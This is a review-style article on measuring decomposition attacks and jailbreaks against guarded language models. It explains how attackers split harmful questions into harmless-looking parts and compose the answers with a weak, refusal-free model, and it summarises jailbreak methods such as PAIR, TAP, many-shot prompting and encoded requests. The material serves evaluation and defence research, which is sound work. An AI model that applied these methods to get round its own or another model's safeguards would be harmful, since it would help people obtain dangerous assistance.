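# Accuracy and usefulness of harmful answers reassembled from harmless-looking questions

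## What it means for a reassembled answer to succeed

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for dangerous help, and they often add filters that screen questions and replies. A model with these protections is a guarded model. Most of the protections check one request or one conversation at a time, so someone who expects a refusal can ask several harmless-looking questions and combine the answers into a response to the harmful one. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, and Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, automated the method, and both groups found that it generally beat the alternatives they compared it with. It is not entirely obvious what "beat" means in such a finding.

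Suppose a chatbot refused all help with building robots. A hobbyist who wants a small robot that follows a black line across the floor could still ask, without mentioning robots, how to run a small electric motor from a battery, how a light sensor tells a dark surface from a pale one, and how a program can correct a steady drift to the left. The replies would contain most of what the hobbyist needs, but someone would still have to work out how the pieces fit together, such as whether the sensor's signal suits the motor controller or whether one battery can power both.

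The chatbot in this story is the target model, a capable model with safeguards that answers the separate questions. The hobbyist is the composer, who joins the answers into one response. In most experiments the composer is a second language model, usually a weak one, meaning a less capable model that complies with harmful requests and that the attacker already has. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can fill this role once someone has removed its refusals. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses one weak model both to break the task into parts and to write the final response from the target model's answers. Only the weak model sees the real goal. Jones and colleagues describe this as a division of work by skill, in which the capable model handles the hard but harmless parts and leaves the easy but malicious ones to the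 weak model.

A decomposition attack differs from a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a guarded model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Glukhov and colleagues build their account on this difference. A successful jailbreak produces a forbidden reply, and one can in principle define the set of such replies and check whether a given reply belongs to it. In a decomposition attack, every reply may be permissible, and the attacker gains from what he can infer from all of them together. Glukhov and colleagues therefore compare how well the attacker can answer the harmful question before and after the exchange, and use the change as a formal measure of leaked information. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a model that refuses flawlessly can contribute to harm without producing a malicious output.

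Measuring success therefore requires examining the joined answer rather than single replies. An inspector who reads only the reply about motors will find a decent lesson about motors. Reading all the replies side by side would reveal more about the hobbyist's intentions, but would not show whether the robot runs.

### Four questions about one answer

Studies of attacks on language models usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which they count the attack as successful. Studies can use at least four different questions to decide whether an attack succeeded.

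One measure of success is whether the model responded at all. The simplest test searches the reply for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as a success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and found this kind of phrase matching in 14 of them. The test tells us almost nothing about a reassembled answer, because the model that puts the answer together is usually one that does not refuse, so it will write something on the subject whatever the target model has supplied.

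Another question is whether the response looks harmful, meaning that it is on topic, detailed, confident and laid out like real instructions. A model judge, which is a language model or trained classifier that scores responses, typically answers this question. Such a judge may be scoring whether the model did what the request asked or whether its output could cause harm, and Wan and colleagues separate the two. For requests about weapons or hacking, their human annotator counted a reply as a success if it complied and gave steps, even if the steps would not work. That rule is reasonable for studying whether a model is willing to comply, but it doesn't show whether anyone could use the result.

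Correctness and completeness are a separate matter, and checking them requires a judge who knows the right answer or a test that reveals it. A plan for the robot with nine sound parts and an undersized battery may read well and still produce a robot that does not move. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which tests software agents on tasks cut into steps, describes a similar failure. In one chain of tasks, the agent completed the first steps correctly, then misread a reply and used the wrong value in every later step. It reported success throughout. The evaluators inspected the final state of the test environment, found none of the required changes, and scored the task as a failure.

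A reassembled answer can also be judged by its uplift, meaning how much it lets someone do that they could not do with what they already had. A correct answer gives no uplift if the attacker could have found it with a search engine, while a patchy one may help a good deal if it supplies the one piece that was missing. Brown and colleagues define uplift as the share of tasks that the attacker completes accurately with the target model's help, minus the share that the weak model completes alone. Other studies use the word more loosely. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), model judges read two joined answers to the same harmful goal and pick the one that offers more "practical capability uplift", based on features such as concrete detail and how well the fragments fit together. This method ranks the judges' impressions and does not measure what anyone could do before and after reading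 the answers.

A response can succeed on any one of the four questions and fail on another, and a percentage alone does not show which question it measures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) draw on measurement theory in *Comparison requires valid measurement* to argue that a study should first define success as the verdict a perfectly informed expert would give, then treat the judge it actually uses as an imperfect stand-in for that verdict. Many studies skip the first step. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate, 23 gave no definition of harm, and only 3 evaluated utility.

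### Why the tests use stand-ins

No responsible researcher will follow a set of dangerous instructions to check whether it is correct. The next best option is to ask an expert, but few people are qualified to judge something like a weapon design. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds that even an expert who finds an answer mediocre cannot tell whether the attack made it worse or the model could not have answered better anyway. Finding out requires comparing it with the answer that an unrestricted model, meaning a capable model without refusals, gives to the same question. A public collection of truly dangerous questions with verified answers would also itself help attackers.

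Researchers therefore use proxies, which are questions with known answers that are closely related to the dangerous material. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the standard set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models withhold selected knowledge, counts 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, starting from accounts of how a model might help someone prepare an attack, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover precursors, neighbours or components of the most hazardous knowledge but deliberately exclude that knowledge itself, and Li, Pan and colleagues removed anything that domain experts flagged as sensitive.

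Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish, then tested models on them privately. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers applied a technique for erasing hazardous knowledge. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for the more dangerous ones, though only for multiple-choice knowledge. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. This limitation is especially important for reassembled answers, because the composer has to do that combining. Picking one of four options is also much easier than writing a plan.

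WMDP has another weakness as a test of attacks. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two guarded models of 2024 and early 2025, answered more than 99.9 percent of its questions without refusing, which leaves an attack little to get around. Glukhov and colleagues therefore kept only questions that a safety filter flagged and put that filter around the target model. Nikolić and colleagues artificially made models refuse the whole topic, and Brown and colleagues generated harder questions that guarded models do refuse. These fixes change how the scores should be interpreted. Scores on ordinary WMDP questions mainly show how splitting questions and joining the answers affects accuracy, and on these Brown and colleagues found that asking in parts did worse than asking directly.

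### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the quantities easiest to tell apart. It has 100 hazardous-knowledge questions with known answers and four ways of answering them. Whenever a question is sent out in parts, the same weak model splits it and combines the answers.

| Who answers, and how | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted model, whole question | 90 |
| Unrestricted model, in parts | 75 |
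| Guarded target model, in parts | 60 |
| Weak model alone, whole question | 30 |

The unrestricted model's accuracy drops from 90 to 75 when it receives the questions in parts. Because this model refuses nothing, the whole 15-point drop is reassembly loss, the accuracy lost by splitting a question that the model would have answered directly. Perhaps nobody asked about a necessary piece, a condition that applied to the whole question was lost in the split, or the composer misread a good answer.

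The drop from 75 to 60 is another 15 points and is due to refusals. Guarded models refuse some of the harmless-looking questions. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 48.3 percent of them. The subtraction isolates the effect of refusals only if the guarded and unrestricted models are equally knowledgeable. Ideally, they are the same model with and without its guard. If the unrestricted model is better, part of the gap reflects that difference.

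Together the two losses lower the attacker's accuracy from 90 to 60, a loss of one third of the unrestricted accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues use a related figure, the jailbreak tax, for the fraction of unrestricted accuracy lost when answers come through a jailbreak. It excludes questions the model didn't answer, so it is not interchangeable with the one third here, which includes losses from refusals.

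Uplift measures how much the target model's help improves on what the weak model can do alone. The weak model gets 30 right alone and 60 with help, so the uplift is 30 points. The attacker has doubled his score, though it is still a third below the 90 that the best available answer would have given him. A developer who wants to know what the guard achieves will care about the shortfall from 90, while someone who worries about the attacker will care more about the gain over 30.

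Neither the loss nor the uplift determines the other. If a better weak model, one that gets 55 right alone, replaced the one in the bottom row and the joined answers stayed at 60, the loss would still be one third, but the uplift would shrink to 5 points. The same attack on the same target would then hardly matter, since the attacker could get nearly as many right answers from the weak model alone.

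Suppose a lenient judge, which accepts any on-topic reply, scores the attack. The composer writes something relevant for 95 of the 100 questions, guessing where the target model refused a part, so the reported success rate is 95 percent, even though at least 35 of those answers are wrong. The attack also appears to outperform the unrestricted model, which got 90 right when it saw the whole question. The weak model alone refuses nothing and stays on topic, so it might also score 95 with this judge. The measured uplift would then be zero, hiding the real advantage the attack gave.

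If the 100 questions have four options each, as in WMDP, blind guessing would get about 25 right, so the weak model's 30 is barely better than chance. If each model answers some questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest, scores of 30, 60 and 90 correspond to about 7, 47 and 87 questions answered without guessing. By this estimate, the uplift is 40 points and the total loss is nearly half, so the raw scores understate both.

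A careful study would also add a row to the table for the weak model splitting the question, answering the parts and joining the answers alone, because splitting might help it even without the target model. Jones and colleagues control for this by having a single model do all three steps. Brown and colleagues ran a similar check on their harder questions, and their weak model alone got only about 28 to 33 percent right. Accuracy well above that level has to come from the target model's answers.

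Even a complete table would only compare models with each other. Brown and colleagues call the weak model a cheap but imperfect substitute for a person without expert training. Its results could understate what such a person can achieve, since a person can search the web, notice that two answers conflict and ask again. They could also overstate it, since the same person may be unable to carry out an instruction that a multiple-choice test would mark as correct.

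## How splitting and joining can lose or preserve information

In the invented example of 100 questions, the unrestricted model lost 15 correct answers to splitting and joining alone. Mistakes can occur when someone splits the question, when the target model answers the parts, or when the composer joins the answers, and any of them can reach the final response unnoticed.

### Where quality is lost

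Whoever splits the question has to know which parts matter. The hobbyist with the line-following robot may ask about the motor, the sensor and the steering program but not how much current the motor draws when it stalls. Nothing looks missing, because every question he did ask has an answer. Omissions can happen even when a strong model has the full solution, which the weak model in a decomposition attack lacks. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Thinking mathematics problems with their full solutions and had it divide the problems into steps. When they inspected problems that a smaller model could not solve from these steps, they found that some lists left out a connecting step.

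The target model may also refuse some of the separate questions. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* distinguishes hard refusals, which give the composer little to use, from partial refusals, which still contain usable fragments. GPT-5.2 gave hard refusals to 1.8 percent of the questions and partial refusals to 19.2 percent. If the composer fills the gaps with guesses, a reader cannot easily tell which sentences came from the target model.

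Even a full set of correct answers may not fit together. For example, one answer might be for a six-volt battery and another for a twelve-volt one. Asking the questions in separate conversations makes such mismatches more likely, because the model has no access to its other replies.

Subquestions can also lack necessary context. The right thickness for a wire depends on the current it carries, so a question that leaves out the current will get a typical value or a range. In an attack, the missing detail may be the one that would have revealed the purpose. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reported a similar problem with ordinary questions in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. Their model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without further context, then repeated them when it got no answer.

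Finally, the composer can have the right material and still get the answer wrong. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) examines systems that search documents several times before answering a scientific question. It distinguishes failures to find the evidence from wrong answers given when the model had the evidence. GPT-5 tended to miss evidence, while Mistral models were good at finding documents but poor at picking out the right information among distractions. A weak composer may also know too little about the subject to notice when a reply is wrong.

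### How small errors add up

As a simple model, suppose an answer has n essential steps, each of which is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that every step is right is then pⁿ.

| Chance that each step is right | All of 10 steps right | All of 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

An error rate of 5 percent per step spoils four in ten ten-step answers and nearly two thirds of twenty-step answers. If a check repairs 80 percent of the errors and never damages a correct step, p rises from 0.95 to 0.99 and the chance of a correct ten-step answer rises from 0.60 to 0.90. If the check also turns one correct step in a hundred into a wrong one, that chance is 0.82.

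The weakest assumption is that mistakes in different steps are independent. If the model has learned something false about the battery, it could get several steps wrong at once, which would concentrate the mistakes in fewer answers. Suppose an answer has ten steps and each is right 95 percent of the time. If the steps were always all right or all wrong, 95 percent of answers would be entirely right. If no two mistakes fell in the same answer, only 50 percent would be. The same per-step accuracy is compatible with anything between these two figures. Checking is also less effective when mistakes cluster this way, because the model will probably fail to catch mistakes that come from the same false information.

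The formula also leaves out errors in joining. If the composer correctly joined ten sound answers only 80 percent of the time, the result would fall from 0.60 to 0.48.

In another respect the model is too pessimistic, because not every error ruins the result. Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted a mistake into one step of a language model's reasoning, let it redo the later steps, and checked whether its final answer changed. The answer changed in 33.6 percent of cases when the language model had answered its subquestions separately, compared with 9.6 percent when it had used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. If only a third of errors mattered, ten steps that were each 95 percent reliable would succeed about 84 percent of the time. That figure is probably too high for a practical plan, because the study used multiple-choice questions, often with only two options, so a language model could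 pick the right one despite faulty reasoning.

### What preserves quality

Overlap between answers can expose errors, but this helps only if the hobbyist can tell which answer is right. Suppose he gets two independent answers for every step, each right 95 percent of the time. If he can always pick the right one when they differ, a step fails only when both are wrong, which happens one time in 400, and all ten steps succeed about 98 percent of the time. If he picks at random when they differ, each step is still right 95 percent of the time, no better than with one answer. Two answers from the same model may also share a mistake, which comparing them won't reveal.

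The hobbyist can settle it by putting the robot on the line and watching, and a programmer can run each piece of code before using it. Wang and colleagues tried this on ten programming problems. With no help, 6.5 percent of attempts passed. A list of the steps raised this to 41.2 percent, and adding code verified to work for the steps raised it to 88.8 percent. Ten problems are very few, but the size of the gain suggests that joining becomes much easier when the parts are known to work.

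A capable composer can recover a great deal from correct parts. In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the intermediate steps of each problem and their answers, but not the original question or the final answer. The model reached the correct final answer on 87.5 percent of GSM8K, a set of school word problems; 99.1 percent of a set of calculations with dates and times; and 99.3 percent of a set of difficult mathematics problems. This was harder than an attack in one way, because an attacker's composer knows the question.

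In most other ways it was easier. A strong model had written the steps and answered them, and An and colleagues kept only problems that this model could finish correctly from every partial set of its own steps. This filter removed more than 40 percent of the difficult mathematics problems. The remaining problems were probably easier than average, since another model's accuracy rose from 36.6 to 46.4 percent on the filtered set. The results show that little has to be lost when the parts are correct and complete and the composer is strong, but not how often an attacker would have such parts.

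The same study shows how much the result depends on the composer. An and colleagues gave six smaller models increasing amounts of help, up to the answer to every step except the last. On 61 problems that combined unit conversion with arithmetic on lengths of time, Llama-3.2-3B still failed 59 percent with full help. Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3.3-8B, which are larger but still small by current standards, solved every problem at some level of help.

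It is less clear whether the benefit comes from the answers to the parts or from the list of parts. An and colleagues took problems that a model had failed alone and solved with help, then replaced the intermediate answers with placeholders. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to about 12 percent, which suggests that success depended almost entirely on the answers. However, they had selected problems that the model solved when given the real answers, which biases the comparison in favour of the answers. Wang and colleagues made a broader comparison on 354 problems. One model solved 96 of them unaided, 123 with the list of steps, and 140 with the list and the correct answers. It still solved 119 with the right list and answers taken from other problems, so knowing what to work out was evidently useful in itself. In a decomposition attack, the weak model has to supply that list, so a strong target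 model may not make up for a poor split.

### Evidence from harmless questions

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or machines can divide complex tasks into small, mostly independent parts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute it to Stuhlmüller (2018). Their own experiment closely resembles a decomposition attack but is harmless. A language model divided each question into subquestions, answered each subquestion in a fresh context without the original question, and used the collected answers to choose a final answer. Later subquestions could draw on earlier answers.

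On 1,200 questions from four public sets, this method got 81.8 percent right. When the model wrote and answered the same kind of subquestions in one continuous context, it got 85.6 percent, so isolating the parts lowered accuracy by about four points. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 86.0 percent. Answering directly after a few worked examples scored 79.7 percent, so splitting was slightly better than answering at once but worse than reasoning about the whole question. These results are evidence that separation reduces accuracy, but they are a poor guide to how much it would do so on a long technical task today, because the experiment used a single model from 2023 and fairly short questions.

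*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right separately but gets the combined question wrong. For example, a model may correctly name a book's author and, separately, give that author's birth year, but give the wrong year when asked for the birth year of the book's author. Press and colleagues described the gap in the GPT-3 family in 2022, and the 2025 study confirmed it in newer models. *AgentCoMa* (2025), which mixes common sense with arithmetic in everyday scenarios, found an average gap of 29 percent. The gap was as large for models trained to reason as for those trained mainly to follow instructions.

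This gap arises when a model faces the whole question without being given the answers to its parts, so a decomposition attack does not necessarily suffer the same loss. Asking about the author first and the birth year second avoids this difficulty, so for some questions splitting may recover an answer that the model would have missed. The more relevant failure for a composer is being unable to answer the whole question even when it has the answers to the parts.

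Wang and colleagues tested for this stricter failure. For each problem, they checked whether a model could solve every intermediate step separately, then let it try the whole problem with no help, with a list of the steps, and with the list plus all the correct intermediate answers. It had eight attempts under each condition, and one success was enough. Across six models, the model solved every step separately but never solved the whole in between 33 and 48 percent of the problems, a failure they call the composition gap. After they removed cases that another model's review attributed to grading errors, 24 to 37 percent remained.

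Those shares do not estimate how often joining fails in general, because Wang and colleagues built a stress set from problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed as a whole despite solving the steps. The remaining failures also include cases where the list of steps was incomplete. Wang and colleagues retested 18 problems that their own audit had marked as genuine failures to combine the intermediate answers. A different model of the same size, given all of those answers, solved 16 of the problems at least once. They also found faulty reference answers in 5 of the 18.

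On one problem, the 8-billion-parameter model solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts, but still failed the whole problem all eight times when given both answers. With the same material, the larger gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts. So composition failures occur, and a better composer can remove some of them, but the evidence for how common they are is much weaker than the headline percentages suggest.

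### Measuring what the attacker learned

A count of correct answers misses changes in confidence. If the attacker's model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 before an attack and 0.95 afterwards, it may have picked that option both times, and its accuracy will not change. Glukhov and colleagues therefore measure leakage from the attacker's belief in the right answer, using the probabilities that its model assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question:

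leakage = final belief × log(final belief ÷ initial belief)

The table below gives sample values, calculated with natural logarithms. Glukhov and colleagues use the beliefs in the top two rows to explain why they chose their formula.

| Initial belief | Final belief | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.08 |

Belief rises ninefold in each of the top two rows, so the logarithm is about 2.20 in both. But an attacker who ends at 0.9 is nearly sure of the right answer, while one who ends at 0.009 still thinks that answer is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying the logarithm by the final belief distinguishes the two cases. The third row shows that leakage, like uplift, depends on the starting point, since an attacker who was already at 0.8 had little left to learn.

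A drawback of the weighting is that it limits how much misleading replies can lower the score. From an initial belief of 0.25 in the right answer, leakage can never fall below about −0.09, and it returns towards zero as that belief disappears. A single question on which belief rises from 0.25 to 0.9 contributes 1.15, which outweighs twelve questions with the worst possible score. The average can therefore be fairly high even if the attacker became confidently wrong on many questions.

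Glukhov and colleagues count only increases in an attacker's confidence in forbidden answers, because a provider has no reason to worry when an attacker becomes sure of something harmless. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, would count any gain in certainty, including certainty about a false or harmless answer. Their approach is sensible for judging a defence, but someone who wants to know whether the joined answers are reliable also needs the error rate.

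Glukhov and colleagues also prove that if a defence keeps the expected leakage from each reply below ε, the total leakage from k replies is at most kε plus a term for the dependence between replies. Suppose one reply gives a random number and another gives the difference between that number and a secret code. Neither reply alone reveals anything about the code, but together they reveal it completely. The extra term covers cases like this, where joining replies produces information that no single reply contained. The limit reduces to kε only if the replies are independent given the attacker's prior beliefs, because the extra term is then zero.

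### A bound on composed risk

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* approaches the problem from the target model's side, with a theorem about how closely the model imitates its training data. The theorem compares two probabilities. The composed risk is the chance that the composer's output falls in a defined set of forbidden outputs when the target model supplies the answers. The reference risk is the same chance when the answers come from the ideal distribution that training tries to copy. The model's excess loss measures how much worse it predicts answers from that distribution than a perfect copy would. For k questions with the same average excess loss, the theorem gives

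|composed risk − reference risk| ≤ √(k × excess loss ÷ 2)

The proof adds up the differences between the model and the ideal distribution across the k answers. Joining the answers cannot increase the total difference, so Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, converts that total into a limit on the difference between the two probabilities.

With five questions and an excess loss of 0.01, the limit is √0.025, or about 0.16. If the reference risk were 0.30, the composed risk would lie between 0.14 and 0.46. With an excess loss of 0.4, the limit is 1, which does not constrain the composed risk because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

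The loss here applies to a whole answer rather than to each token (a word or piece of a word). For an answer of 100 tokens, a total loss of 0.4 is only 0.004 per token. Long answers from real models could easily exceed that, which would make the bound uninformative. Nobody can calculate the excess loss directly, because the ideal distribution is unknown.

A smaller excess loss brings the composed risk closer to the reference risk, which may be higher or lower, so the theorem does not prove that larger models are more dangerous. If the training data lacks the information needed for a forbidden answer, a model that matches the data more closely may still not supply it. The ideal distribution can also contain human mistakes, which a perfect copy would reproduce. An incorrect output can still belong to the forbidden set unless the set is defined to include only correct ones. The proof also assumes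 that the model answers each question independently and that the questions are fixed in advance, so it does not cover an attacker who notices a contradiction and asks a follow-up question.

The paper also describes a small experiment testing whether models can recover complete instructions from the separate facts behind them. The researchers took 100 how-to instructions from WikiHow, had a language model break them into facts, and added only the facts to ordinary web text. They then trained small three-layer models of different widths on this material and measured how much probability each gave to the withheld instructions. Wider models gave the instructions higher probability. This is consistent with larger models being better at recovering instructions from scattered facts, but wider models usually predict all text better, so the result needs a control.

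The paper's main text and appendix give incompatible descriptions of its control. According to the main text, the researchers compared the first set of instructions with another 100, and the training data contained the facts for both sets. The first set was easier to predict, increasingly so in wider models, but that may only mean that its text is easier. According to the appendix, the researchers trained separate models on the facts for each set and tested them on the same instructions. That would be a much better control, because any difference would come from having the relevant facts.

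On either description, the experiment measures how well a model predicts a given text, which is different from writing a correct one. The paper proves that the probability of a specific forbidden output sets a minimum for the composed risk, but that minimum is negligible for long texts. At an average loss of 1 per token, the minimum for a 100-token text would be less than 10⁻⁴³. The small models also combined the facts during training, whereas the composer in an attack has to combine a handful of replies after the target model has given them.

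## Tests with known answers: single-prompt jailbreaks

A single-prompt jailbreak doesn't split a question or join answers, so if the answer is worse than the one the model would have given freely, the jailbreak caused the loss. This makes lost accuracy easier to measure for a jailbreak than for a decomposition attack.

### Making harmless questions forbidden

Nikolić and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken. They made a model refuse biology and mathematics questions with known answers, jailbroke it, and compared its accuracy with that of the original model.

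The biology questions were 1,000 items from WMDP. The math questions came from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems graded in five difficulty levels. The models were three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. All four date from 2024.

Nikolić and colleagues produced the refusals in three ways. One was to add an instruction not to answer questions on the topic to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA then refused 99.6 percent of the GSM8K problems, but the largest LLaMA refused only 78.3 percent and the smallest 69.5 percent. Another was finetuning, or further training, on questions from the topic paired with refusals, after which the two smaller LLaMA models refused about 95 percent of the problems.

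The remaining method changed the questions instead of the model. GPT-4o reworded GSM8K math problems to be about subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, keeping the numbers and logic the same. The resulting set, EvilMath, triggers the safety training that a commercial model already has, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8 percent of the questions. This is the most realistic of the three methods because the researchers didn't have to add the refusals themselves.

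Rewording could also make a problem harder or spoil it. To check for this, Nikolić and colleagues reworded the problems again, using harmless subjects like mythical creatures and magic potions. The resulting set, UnicornMath, is about as strange as EvilMath. They kept an EvilMath question only if the target model solved the UnicornMath version, and they used the model's accuracy on UnicornMath as the baseline.

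This filter is sensible, but it means that some of the measured loss could be chance. A model that solves a problem half the time may pass the filter by solving it once and then fail the EvilMath version, even if the jailbreak did not impair the model. Nikolić and colleagues list a baseline of 56.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku on UnicornMath, which presumably describes the questions before filtering, since the model had solved every question that passed.

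### The formula and its denominator

Nikolić and colleagues calculate the jailbreak tax as follows:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ baseline accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy leaves out unanswered questions, which keeps the quality of the answers separate from how often the attack gets one. (One passage of the paper calls a jailbreak successful only if the answer is correct. On that reading, accuracy among successes would always be 100 percent, so the formula must count any answer in the requested format.)

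A jailbroken model's measured accuracy depends on whether the denominator includes questions it didn't answer. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right before anyone makes it refuse. Under a jailbreak, it answers 70 of them and gets 56 right, which is 80% of the questions it answered but 56% of all 100.

| Questions counted | Jailbroken accuracy | Loss relative to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The 70 it answered | 80% | 11% |
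| All 100 | 56% | 38% |

The 11 percent figure is more useful for judging how far to trust a given reply, and the 38 percent figure is a better guide to how much of the topic the attack makes accessible.

The smaller figure can also understate the loss of accuracy, because it compares the jailbroken model's accuracy on the 70 questions it answered with the original model's accuracy on all 100. Models may be more willing or able to answer the easier questions. If the original model got 68 of those 70 right, the jailbreak reduced accuracy on them by 18 percent.

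### What the attacks cost

Nikolić and colleagues tried eight attacks. Two reversed the method that had produced the refusals. Another showed the model a long series of forbidden questions with answers. Others translated the question or added text that a search algorithm had optimised. In the last two, PAIR and TAP, a second language model kept rewriting the prompt until the target model answered.

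The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks. Nikolić and colleagues report a loss of up to 92 percent on mathematics. In one test, PAIR reduced the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA's accuracy on GSM8K by 91 percent. The model had solved 93.9 percent of these school problems before, so that leaves it with about 8 percent. The attack that used a long series of examples largely preserved accuracy.

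It isn't clear why rewriting lowers accuracy so much. The rewriting model may drop or distort something the question needs. To prevent this, Nikolić and colleagues instructed the rewriting model in TAP, and in one version of PAIR, to leave the question alone and change only the text around it. TAP still lowered accuracy by more than 40 percent on the hardest MATH problems, so either the surrounding text was enough to cause errors in the target model's answers or the rewriting model changed the question anyway.

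In one of their examples, the problem asks how much more one worker earns than another after 20 shipments and several pay rises, with wages in kilograms of goods. The model correctly answered 20 kilograms on the harmless version. After a jailbreak on the EvilMath version, it applied some of the pay rises to the wrong shipments and got 7, but it explained its answer in detail, and a reader who had not done the calculation would have had little reason to doubt it.

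An attack's success rate did not reliably predict how much it lowered the model's accuracy. PAIR and TAP each got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99 percent of the EvilMath questions, while the attacks on that model lowered its accuracy by up to 26 percent. With the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, the attack that used a long series of examples got answers to fewer than 20 percent of the WMDP questions, but those answers were nearly as accurate as usual. Ranking attacks by how often the model responds could therefore put one that gets mostly useless answers above one that rarely works but gets good answers.

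Most attacks reduced accuracy by about the same proportion in the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA as in the two smaller models. On WMDP, the attacks that worked most often on the largest model also tended to reduce its accuracy the most. Harder problems did not consistently lead to larger losses. PAIR reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy by more than 80 percent on the hardest level of MATH, but both PAIR and TAP caused larger losses on the school problems.

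Comparisons between biology and mathematics need some care because the WMDP questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25 percent of them right. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA got 79.2 percent right before any refusals, so a jailbreak that reduced it to guessing would have a tax of 68 percent. Guessing doesn't help with mathematics problems that require a free numerical answer, which may partly explain why the largest losses appear in mathematics.

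### Ruling out damage from the refusal training

Another explanation is that making the model refuse had already damaged it. If so, no jailbreak could recover the lost ability, and the tax would be weak evidence about the effects of jailbreaks.

The two attacks that reverse the refusal method are the main control for whether that method damaged the model's ability. When the refusals came from the system prompt, adding an instruction that cancelled the ban fully restored the model's accuracy on both biology and mathematics. The model therefore still had the ability, and other attacks failed to bring it out. When the refusals came from finetuning, more finetuning on ordinary questions and answers largely restored accuracy. This is somewhat weaker evidence, because training on correct answers may refresh the skill as well as remove the refusals.

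Nikolić and colleagues also tested the smallest LLaMA on subjects it had not learned to refuse. The original model scored 83.6 percent on questions from the humanities and social sciences, and the version finetuned to refuse mathematics scored 84.6 percent. The original scored 88.5 percent on easy MATH problems, and the version finetuned to refuse biology scored 87.0 percent. The refusal training evidently did not weaken the model in general. These tests didn't measure its ability in the refused subject, for which the reversal attacks are better evidence.

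### An early test that found little loss

Other early evidence was mixed. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that jailbreaks lowered GPT-4o's scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) found almost no loss in agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as web search and email.

Andriushchenko and colleagues' test has 110 basic tasks that are openly malicious, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. The tools are simulated and don't affect the outside world. Most of the scoring uses fixed checks, such as whether the agent sent a message to the right address, and a language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is convincing. The researchers used a single jailbreak template and left refused tasks out of the comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9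 percent on the harmful tasks and 82 percent on the harmless ones. GPT-4o scored 84.2 and 89.9 percent.

Those are relative losses of about 0.1 percent and 6 percent. The choice of denominator matters a lot here too. With refused tasks included, the jailbroken scores were 68.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 72.7 percent for GPT-4o, about 16 and 19 percent below the scores on the harmless tasks.

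The result shows that a jailbreak can leave a model's ability to use tools nearly intact, but not that this is usual. It comes from one template, and Nikolić and colleagues found that different attacks reduced model performance by very different amounts. The tasks were also fairly easy, averaging three or four tools each, and Andriushchenko and colleagues say they designed the test mainly to measure refusals.

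### Newer models lose less

By 2026 the models had improved a great deal. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models from Anthropic, where all four authors work. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards for a reward or as professional testers, and the rest came from published research. Nineteen of the 28 disguise the text of a request with some kind of code.

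The five tests are all multiple-choice and mostly about biology. They include GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the biology part of WMDP. The other three cover virology (VCT), laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) and planning gene cloning (CloningScenarios). All the questions are harmless enough for the models to answer normally, so the baseline is the same model without a jailbreak.

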